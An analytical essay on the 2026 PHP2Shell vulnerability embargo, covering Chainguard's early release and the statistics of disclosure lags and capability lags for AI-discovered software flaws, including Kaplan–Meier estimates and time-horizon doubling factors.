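*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports the account of Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, a company that supplies repaired, ready-to-run copies of open-source software. Lorenc says one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard used its own tools and an advanced AI model, with a basic prompt asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and found the same issue. The company received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched.

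This is the situation Madhavapeddy described. Chainguard knew nothing about the flaw on Friday morning and had found it by Saturday from a hint that named only the software. An ordinary criminal might have needed longer, because Chainguard has its own tools and experienced staff.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October, 21:03 | The PHP project reserves two CVE numbers |
| 16 October | Chainguard hears a rumour and finds the flaw that night |
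| 17 October | Amazon's sensors record an attempt to exploit it |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard releases software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 13:48 | The first CVE record appears, alongside PHP's release |

The times for the CVE records come from *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a page where GreyNoise, a company that runs internet sensors, tracked the attacks. The name PHP2Shell covers both flaws.

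The CVE numbers leaked with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of the actual 9.2, but without technical details. A forum user later admitted to accidentally breaking the news embargo and said they hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

The Foundation responded by bringing the release forward to 21 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation decided against an immediate release because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have known about the danger without having an easy way to update.

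Calif's video, which showed the firm's exploit working against real targets, did more damage. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation says the video sped up other people's attempts to write exploits. By that evening several purported exploits were circulating, but the PHP team did not find any that worked.

### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard released its fixed software more than six hours before everyone else. The Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while other users were waiting for it. Greig quotes it as saying the release "disregarded weeks of work by many parties".

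Lorenc confirmed the early release and defended it. He said that Chainguard had needed little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, that much about the coming fixes was already public, and that several security vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once there is evidence of exploitation, and that Chainguard had made the repaired software available to anyone, not just its customers.

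Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member who wrote the foundation's statement, replied that there had been no confirmed exploits, only people "probing, trying to exploit". He also said that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Barnes points out that neither man says exactly who heard what, or when.

Barnes thinks the decision was wrong and that no embargo would survive if probing were enough to end it, since someone is always probing. That seems right as a general rule. Close to 100 vendors had held back so that their customers would be protected together, and one of them decided for the rest. Lorenc's argument that the flaw was easy to find is stronger than the argument that it was being exploited, because it holds even if the reports of attacks were wrong. If one company could find the flaw overnight, others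 who heard the rumour could too.

The six hours probably made little difference, for better or worse. The video had been circulating for almost twelve hours when Chainguard released the fix. GreyNoise recorded its earliest related activity at 08:36, less than an hour after the release, but its count starts that day, and the activity was a scan that may have had nothing to do with Chainguard. GreyNoise's sensors recorded no successful attack for another week.

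### Which date counts as the discovery

The PHP case shows how much the measured delay depends on the chosen start date. These intervals are for the memory flaw, and all end with the fix on 21 October 2026.

| Date taken as the discovery | Days until the fix |
|---|---|
| A developer notices the problem, 2024 | At least 659 |
| First working exploit, between 30 July and 11 August 2026 | 71–83 |
| Calif and OpenAI report it, 11 August | 71 |
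| Wiz reports it, 24 August | 58 |
| Chainguard finds it, 16 October | 5 |

The Foundation doesn't give the day on which its developer noticed the problem, so the first figure starts from the last day of 2024. Counting from the first version of the audit report, on 6 September, gives 775 days.

The date of the exploit is also approximate. If Calif built it during its audit, it dates from between 30 July and 11 August, when Calif's report described a complete takeover of a server. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* says researchers working with AI needed two weeks to turn the old bug into working exploits, which roughly fits these dates. If the other researcher Calif credited had started earlier, the figure would be higher.

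For Calif's discovery, the publication lag divides as follows:

publication lag = (0 to 12 days before the report) + 71 + 0 = 71 to 83 days

The last stage lasted zero days because the CVE records and the fix came out together. The leak on the afternoon of 20 October might reduce the total by a day, but nobody could tell from the numbers that circulated what was wrong with PHP.

Counting from 2024 shows how long PHP's developers knew of a problem that users didn't know about. That is a fair measure of how long users went without a repair that someone could have made, but it shouldn't count towards the delay in AI discoveries, since a person noticed the problem. The five days for Chainguard are misleadingly short, because its AI discovery became public that quickly only after others had already spent more than two months on the fix.

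Including every finder in an average of AI publication lags would therefore make rediscovered flaws seem to have become public faster than they did. For flaws with several finders, it is better to measure the lag from the earliest AI discovery.

### Whether AI found the flaw before attackers

Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, calls the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries by AI to date. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, frontier AI had found the flaw before attackers did. OpenAI sells such models, so it has an interest in making this claim.

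The day after the release, Amazon announced that its sensors had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the fix (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on real systems, according to *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other security companies also saw attempts before the fix.

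These records are consistent with OpenAI's account. AI was still first, since Calif had reported the flaw 67 days before the attempt that Amazon saw. But the records also show that attackers knew something about the flaw before defenders were ready.

The first attempt came one day after a researcher's hint to Chainguard, when dozens of companies had been told about the flaw or were about to be. The attacker may have heard a similar rumour, or the traffic may have come from someone in the embargoed group testing their own defences. The attacker may also have found the flaw independently and been using it more quietly for some time. Amazon's record doesn't show which explanation is right, and sensors can only detect attacks that reach them.

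OpenAI's claim also depends on what "found" means, because PHP's own developers had noticed the problem in 2024 and suspected it was exploitable. AI-assisted researchers produced a working attack in two weeks or less, which the people who knew the code best had failed to do. That is impressive, and arguably more worrying than finding an unknown flaw, because many projects must have half-understood problems that they have never had time to fix.

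### What the embargo achieved

The case for the embargo is that it gave PHP's developers ten weeks to fix a problem they had been unable to fix for two years. If Calif had published on 11 August, every site running a vulnerable version would have been exposed, with no fix available and several bad options for making one. When the details came out, distributors had packages ready or nearly ready and Cloudflare had protections in place.

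Attackers also took longer than defenders feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. But on 23 October, dozens of experts told Greig that none of the attempts had succeeded, and that most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack and then withdrawn the claim. However, Google's John Hultquist thought limited exploitation might already have begun.

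On 26 October, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. GreyNoise saw its first successful attack early on 28 October, more than six days after publication. By then it had counted 209,276 attempts, two of them successful. Later that day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. Anyone who updated within a couple of days was probably safe, which is a better outcome than predicted by the model in which attackers exploit a flaw as soon as its fix appears.

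The first argument against the embargo is that users could not protect themselves while it lasted. For 71 days they ran software that outsiders could take over, while knowledge of how to do it spread from one security firm to about 100 companies and then to whoever sent the traffic that Amazon recorded. Someone with a very sensitive site might have taken it offline or added protections in August if anyone had told them about the risk.

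Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether they had installed it. A public warning a week earlier that an important PHP update was coming could have spread out that work. But it would also have prompted attackers with AI models to search PHP, and Chainguard's experience suggests that some would have found the flaw that night.

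Many sites gained nothing from the private repair, so their only protection was secrecy, which was bound to end. The official fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix. VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses suspicious files, counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) openly showed a version that the project no longer supports.

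On balance, the embargo seems to have been worthwhile. The strongest evidence is that no successful attack was confirmed during the 71 days, though a quiet one could have escaped notice. The value of the final week is more doubtful, when about 100 companies knew and the fix was nearly finished. An earlier release would have reached some users before their distributors were ready. Waiting allowed a few more days of preparation, but by 17 October secrecy was already failing, and the coordinators couldn't see how badly until the CVE numbers appeared online.

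The outcome for PHP would have been much better if the developers had agreed on a fix in 2024. There would have been no later arguments about who released what six hours early.

### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI expects AI-found flaws to become more common, and it drew on the PHP case for a five-stage plan to handle them. Under the plan, the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

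That principle is reasonable because maintainers know which distributors and hosting companies can protect the most users, and they bear much of the burden when a secret gets out. In the PHP case, Chainguard got its first hint from one of the researchers. If the PHP team had controlled that decision, it might have told Chainguard later, with clear conditions, or not at all.

The principle would not have stopped the forum user, who didn't know there were restrictions, or Calif, which had reported the flaw itself and published the video by accident. It also gives maintainers more work. PHP had a foundation, several full-time staff and OpenAI's help in coordinating the response, but a project with two volunteers would have trouble choosing among 100 companies, let alone checking that each had understood the terms.

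Enforcement is the harder problem. If a company breaks an embargo, maintainers can leave it out of the next one. That threat used to be serious, because a company without advance notice had to wait for the public fix. But Chainguard needed only a hint and one night to find the flaw itself. A company that can do that loses less by being excluded, and it can publish a fix whenever it likes because it hasn't promised to wait.

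## How large the lag is

The median publication lag for AI-discovered flaws with public dates is somewhere between three and twelve weeks. This underestimates the lag for AI discoveries in general because it excludes flaws that are still secret. Allowing for them raises the median to about two and a half months for the vendors and projects Project Zero reports to, and probably to more than five months for the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects.

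### Twelve cases with dates

Dates are from 2026 unless the table shows another year. A dash marks a missing date, "by" marks the latest possible date, and a range means the event happened sometime within it.

| Flaw (finder) | Discovery | Report | Fix | First public notice | Full details | AI credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, three flaws (AISLE) | 9–16 Aug 2025 | Within hours | Sep 2025 | Sep 2025 | — | 29 Oct 2025 |
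| OpenSSL, CVE-2025-11187 (AISLE) | — | By 30 Sep 2025 | 27 Jan | 27 Jan | — | By Feb |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2025-15469 (AISLE) | — | By 6 Jan | 27 Jan | 27 Jan | — | By Feb |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2026-28386 (AISLE) | — | 6 Jan | 7 Apr | 7 Apr | — | — |
| Ghostscript (Anthropic) | — | — | Unreleased on 20 Feb | By 20 Feb | — | By 20 Feb |
| Microsoft online services (XBOW) | — | — | — | Mar | — | Mar |
| FreeBSD, CVE-2026-4747 (Anthropic) | By 19 Mar | 19 Mar | 24 Mar | 24 Mar–7 Apr | 7 Apr | 7 Apr |
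| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-12340 (Anthropic) | 24 Mar | 26 Mar | 24 Jun | 24 Jun–17 Aug | 17 Aug | 17 Aug |
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5194 (Anthropic) | 26 Mar | 26 Mar | 8 Apr | 9 Apr | 2 Jun | About 22 May |
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5466 (Anthropic) | 29 Mar | 5 Apr | 8 Apr | 8 Apr–20 May | 20 May | 20 May |
| Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 (Anthropic) | — | — | By 7 Apr | 7 Apr | — | By 2 Nov |
| PHP memory flaw (Calif) | 30 Jul–11 Aug | 11 Aug | 21 Oct | 21 Oct | — | Oct |

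The first three OpenSSL flaws AISLE found have the clearest starting dates. Stanislav Fort, the company's chief scientist, wrote that its system found them over eight days and that the company reported each within hours (Fort, 2025, *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*). Fort's post crediting the AI came out on 29 October, at least four weeks after the flaws became public.

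The dates for AISLE's later flaws are less precise. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company as saying that in the fall and winter of 2025 it reported all twelve of the flaws made public in January. OpenSSL reserved a CVE number for one of them on 30 September (GCVE, *Improper validation of PBMAC1 parameters in PKCS#12 MAC verification*, 2026) and for another on 6 January (GCVE, *'openssl dgst' one-shot codepath silently truncates inputs >16MB*, 2026). If OpenSSL reserved each number after hearing about the flaw, the public waited at least 119 days to learn of the first and at least 21 to learn of the second.

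AISLE and Anthropic both found CVE-2026-28386. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026) dates AISLE's report to 6 January, 91 days before publication, and Anthropic's to 10 March, 28 days before. The table uses AISLE's date because the lag runs from the earliest AI discovery. That date can't be determined for another flaw in the same release, because OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists eight finders, including one from AISLE, without giving each one's report date.

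Anthropic publishes a timeline for each finding it has revealed, but some of the dates are wrong or misleading. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) dates the fix for CVE-2026-5466 to 7 May, but also gives the fixed version as 5.9.1, which was already out in April. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) lists 5.9.1 as the first release without another flaw, CVE-2026-5194, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) dates the fix for that flaw to 8 April. wolfSSL therefore seems to have fixed CVE-2026-5466 in about 3 days, not the 32 that Anthropic's dates imply.

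The reveal dates are unreliable too, as Garrity found. Anthropic lists one as 20 May, two days before it published the ledger. It labels the discovery dates "Discovered or logged", so they may be later than the actual discoveries.

The remaining cases are less complete:

- The third wolfSSL flaw took exactly 90 days to fix, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026).
- NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) shows that Amazon submitted the record for Firecracker on 7 April, but not when Anthropic found the flaw.
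- A February message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026) noted that Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, had changed its code but not yet released the fix. Anthropic had already written publicly about the flaw, so the last stage of its publication lag is negative.
- Microsoft credited XBOW in March, but there are no documented dates for the earlier stages.
- Google's Big Sleep has no row. The notices that Willis (2025) describes give the report date and the deadline, so on their own they can't provide a publication lag.

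| Stage | Usable cases | Median (days) | Range (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to report | 5 | 0–2 | 0–12 |
| Report to fix | 7 | 16–52 | 3–91 |
| Fix to first public notice | 9 | 0 | 0–54 |
| Discovery to first public notice | 9 | 21–83 | 5 to at least 119 |
| Fix to full details | 4 | 48 | 14–55 |
| First public notice to AI credit | 8 | 0–37 | 0–58 |

Some medians are ranges because the underlying dates are imprecise. Where the discovery date is missing or later than the report date, the lag in the fourth row starts at the report date and is therefore a minimum. The Ghostscript case isn't in the third row because there is no release date to count from.

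The first row is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's long review queue. Anthropic had 23,019 candidates on 22 May and had reported 5,087 findings by 2 November. Even if all of those findings came from the May candidates, 78% of the candidates would still have been unreported after 164 days. Some candidates were surely false or duplicates, but the main reason for the difference is that most flaws with public dates are ones somebody checked and reported quickly.

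### Why published cases make the lag look short

Suppose a finder discovers one flaw a day, publishes half of them after 30 days and the other half after 150. The true average lag is 90 days. After 180 days, the finder has published 75 of the fast flaws, but only 15 of the slow ones, because the other slow flaws are less than 150 days old. The average for the published flaws is:

(75 × 30 + 15 × 150) ÷ 90 = 50 days

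An outsider who studied only those 90 flaws would underestimate the lag by almost half. The error is larger when discoveries are increasing, as they were throughout 2026, because more of the flaws are recent. Epoch AI similarly warns that its CVE counts leave out vulnerabilities that have been found but not yet disclosed.

Waiting longer would reduce the problem. If the finder stopped searching and the outsider checked again 150 days later, every flaw would be public and the average would be correct. But by then the estimate would apply to an old model and perhaps an old disclosure policy.

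### The survival curve

A better method is to estimate the survival curve S(t), the share of findings still unpublished t days after discovery. The median lag is the first day on which S(t) is 0.5 or less.

The usual way to estimate the curve from incomplete data is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If a finding has been secret for 50 days so far, we don't know its final lag, only that it is longer than 50 days. The method counts the finding as still secret through day 50 and leaves it out after that.

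Suppose a developer has ten findings. Five became public after 20, 45, 60, 80 and 100 days. The other five are still secret, and their ages are 30, 50, 70, 90 and 120 days. On each day with a publication, the method multiplies the previous value of S(t) by the share of observed findings that remained secret:

new S(t) = old S(t) × (1 − published that day ÷ still under observation)

| Day | Still under observation | Published | Calculation | S(t) |
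|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 45 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 × 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 6 | 1 | 0.79 × 5/6 | 0.66 |
| 80 | 4 | 1 | 0.66 × 3/4 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.49 × 1/2 | 0.25 |

By day 45, only eight of the ten findings are still under observation, because one became public on day 20 and another is only 30 days old. The curve drops below 0.5 on day 80, so the median lag is 80 days, compared with 60 days for the five published findings alone.

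The method assumes that findings still under embargo will become public at the same rate as others of the same age. If developers fix the most difficult flaws last, the true lag is longer than the estimate.

No AI developer publishes enough dates for outsiders to draw this curve for its discoveries, but Project Zero publishes enough to draw one for the time from report to fix. Its 2026 table covers 57 fixed flaws and 50 unfixed ones, not all of them found by AI. The median time to fix is 42 days for the fixed flaws alone and 71 days by the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which includes the unfixed ones. Leaving out the unfixed flaws therefore lowers the estimate by about 40%.

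| Days after the report | Estimated share still without a fix |
|---|---|
| 14 | 92% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 60 | 57% |
| 90 | 20% |

The median doesn't depend much on what happens to the 14 Apple reports that were 68 or 70 days old when Project Zero updated its table. It would have been 69 days if Apple had fixed them all the next day, and 73 if Apple had left them open for months. The choice of vendors matters more. Vendors often fix several flaws on the same date, so the 107 reports provide less information than 107 unrelated cases would.

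### Findings that will never be published

Some findings stay confidential permanently, for example because a client paid for the test or a maintainer fixed the flaw silently. If an analyst treats them as ordinary open cases, the Kaplan–Meier method assumes they will eventually become public. It is better to estimate their share separately:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t)

Here p is the share of findings that will never be published, and S₀(t) is the survival curve for the rest. Suppose 30% of findings will never be published and the ten-finding curve describes the rest. On day 80, the share still secret is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.49 ≈ 0.64, so the median hasn't been reached. On day 100, it is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 ≈ 0.47, so the median is 100 days instead of 80. If p is above 0.5, there is no median, because more than half of the findings never become public.

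The value of p depends heavily on where the flaw was found. For most penetration tests it is probably close to 1. For Anthropic's open-source findings, some evidence comes from a message on the Openwall (2026) mailing list, which quotes the company's dashboard from 22 May. Maintainers had fixed 97 flaws, of which 88 had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory and nine (9%) had neither. Some of those nine may have received one later, and Anthropic may reveal others itself, so 9% is only a rough indication of the share of fixed flaws that might never get a public notice.

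Withdrawn and duplicate findings, which make up 2,073 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger (28%), also need separate treatment. An analyst should remove duplicates because another entry tracks the disclosure of the same flaw. Withdrawals are harder to handle because Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding was wrong, if it duplicated a known issue, or if an edit gave it a new hash. The analyst should also remove false findings, but an edited finding is still secret under its new entry. If a finding was withdrawn before it was revealed, the ledger doesn't show why.

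### The total lag

There is no single good estimate for all AI discoveries, so it makes more sense to give one for each kind:

| Kind of finding | Median publication lag |
|---|---|
| The dated cases above | 21–83 days |
| Flaws reported quickly to vendors like those in Project Zero's table | About 71–83 days |
| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects | Probably more than 164 days |
| All of Anthropic's candidates | More than 164 days, if there is a median at all |
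| Penetration tests | Usually no median, because most findings stay confidential |

The second estimate adds the Kaplan–Meier median of 71 days to the 0 to 12 days that finders took to report the dated cases. It assumes that the vendor publishes an advisory with its fix. Adding medians from different samples isn't strictly correct, but the error is probably small compared with the uncertainty about which vendors to include.

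The third estimate comes from the reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May. At most 39% of them had a known fix 164 days later, and some of the unfixed flaws stayed unpublished after their deadline. The median lag could be shorter than 164 days if more than about a fifth of the reports were invalid and every known fix was for one of the valid ones. But some of the fixes were surely for later reports, so a median of more than five months is much more likely.

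The upper estimates also apply to most of what AI has found, at least by number. Anthropic alone had 37,966 candidates by November, compared with 107 reports in Project Zero's table.

### Capability lag

A developer needs only a few good examples to show what its model can do, and the quickest fixes can provide them before the median finding becomes public. In Project Zero's table, an estimated 8% of flaws had a fix within 14 days. If a developer reported 100 flaws and each independently had an 8% chance of becoming public that quickly, the chance that none did would be about 0.02% (0.92^100). Flaws in the same program aren't independent, but a developer with many findings can still usually publish something long before most of them are public.

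It can also announce results without identifying any flaws. The capability lag therefore depends more on the developer's choices, and the known cases vary a lot:

| Ability or result | First known | Made public | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE's system finds flaws in OpenSSL | 9 August 2025 | By 29 October 2025 | At most 81 |
| Mythos Preview finds serious flaws | 24 February–24 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 14–42 |
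| AI's cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months | February 2026 | May 2026 | 62–119 |
| Mythos Preview breaks HAWK | June 2026 or earlier | 28 July 2026 | At least 28 |

The third case comes from a government tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI disclosed that it had estimated the trend internally in February. By the time it published the estimate, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already done substantially better than the trend predicted.

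AISI has also released results much later. Its first public analysis of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, compared new results with internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 (AISI (2026)). The analysis also covered a model from June 2026, so it was published at least eight months after the newest of the earlier models came out.

These cases suggest a capability lag of about two weeks to four months for results that become public. That is generally shorter than the publication lag for Anthropic's open-source findings, but not necessarily shorter than the lag for an individual flaw. AISLE's first OpenSSL flaws, for example, became public in September 2025, weeks before the post that credited its AI. By contrast, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's ability while more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed.

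The survival problem applies here too. If a developer noticed a new ability in August 2026 and still hasn't disclosed it, that ability is missing from the table. Outsiders can't correct for this with the Kaplan–Meier method because they don't know how many undisclosed abilities there are or when developers first saw them.

### From days to capability

A delay of two months matters more when AI is improving quickly. If ability doubles every D days, evidence that is L days old understates current ability by a factor of:

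2^(L/D)

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A time horizon measures how long a task a model can handle, based on how long the task takes human experts. METR fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the estimated chance is 50% (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*).

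The factor is 2^(71/110) ≈ 1.6 for a 71-day lag and 2^(120/110) ≈ 2.1 for a 120-day lag. If the public evidence shows a model completing 10-hour tasks half the time, the best model 71 days later would complete 16-hour tasks at the same rate.

METR's measure covers mostly software tasks, so it may not give the right rate for hacking. The newest published doubling time for cyber tasks is AISI's 4.7 months, or about 143 days. It uses a stricter standard, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026)). At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 71 days and 1.8 in 120 days.

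| Estimate | Doubling time (days) | Factor for a 42-day lag | 71 days | 120 days | 164 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | 110 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| METR, January 2026 | 131 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| AISI, February 2026, cyber | 143 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Lyptus Research, trend since 2024, cyber | 173 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The January figure comes from *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post about an earlier version of METR's measurements. Lyptus, an AI safety research firm, tested its tasks with ten professional security experts and found that AI offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026).

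The cyber figures are probably too slow for late 2026. AISI's estimate fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November and February, and the two models it tested next exceeded both trends, though AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new one. I would therefore treat 1.4 only as a lower estimate for a flaw that became public in November.

The factor describes task length, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long won't necessarily find twice as many flaws or be twice as likely to break into a network. The factor is also an average, and developers release models at intervals, so a 71-day delay may hide no progress or a very large jump, like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on the Firefox exploit test.

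Evidence also keeps ageing after publication. If a result is 71 days old when it comes out and the next one appears 60 days later, the newest public evidence is on average 101 days old over those 60 days. With METR's doubling time, the average gap is then a factor of about 1.9, up from 1.6 at publication.

### What the new deadlines would change

From February 2027, Project Zero will publish every flaw 60 days after its report, and from January 2028 after 30 days. If vendors publish an advisory with each fix but work no faster than they did in 2026, the Kaplan–Meier curve gives these results:

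| Deadline | Median time from report to publication | Flaws published before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 71 days | 20% |
| 60 days | 60 days | 57% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 79% |

The public would learn about flaws sooner, but most would not yet have a fix. Project Zero hopes to avoid this by getting vendors to patch faster, and Silvanovich describes the schedule as "challenging but realistic". The 79% shows how much faster they would need to be. At METR's current doubling time, cutting the median from 71 days to 30 would reduce the factor from 1.6 to 1.2. If the doubling time also halved by 2028, a 30-day lag would cover as much progress as a 60-day lag does now, and the factor would still be about 1.5.

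The effect on Anthropic's reports could be larger. Under its rules for 2027, high- and critical-severity flaws would become public within 44 days of the report, including the 14-day extension, and other flaws within 59. The median is now probably more than 164 days, so this change would cut the factor from at least 2.8 to 1.3 or 1.5. To achieve this, Anthropic would have to enforce its deadlines much more consistently than it has so far, and the policy still allows it to adjust them in extenuating circumstances.

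Neither policy limits the time before a report. If a finding waits 100 days for review and the vendor then takes 71 days to fix it, the total is 171 days. A 60-day deadline reduces that to 160 days, and a 30-day deadline reduces it to 130, with review accounting for more than three quarters of the lag.

The deadlines also don't apply to flaws that vendors find in their own products, confidential tests for clients, or OpenAI's reports. They don't require a developer to reveal a model's abilities or to say that an AI found a particular flaw, so the capability lag could stay the same even if every finder met its deadline.

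Shorter deadlines might even lengthen the wait before a flaw is reported. If maintainers have only 30 days to fix each serious flaw, they will probably ask Anthropic for fewer reports at a time, and the rest will wait in its queue.
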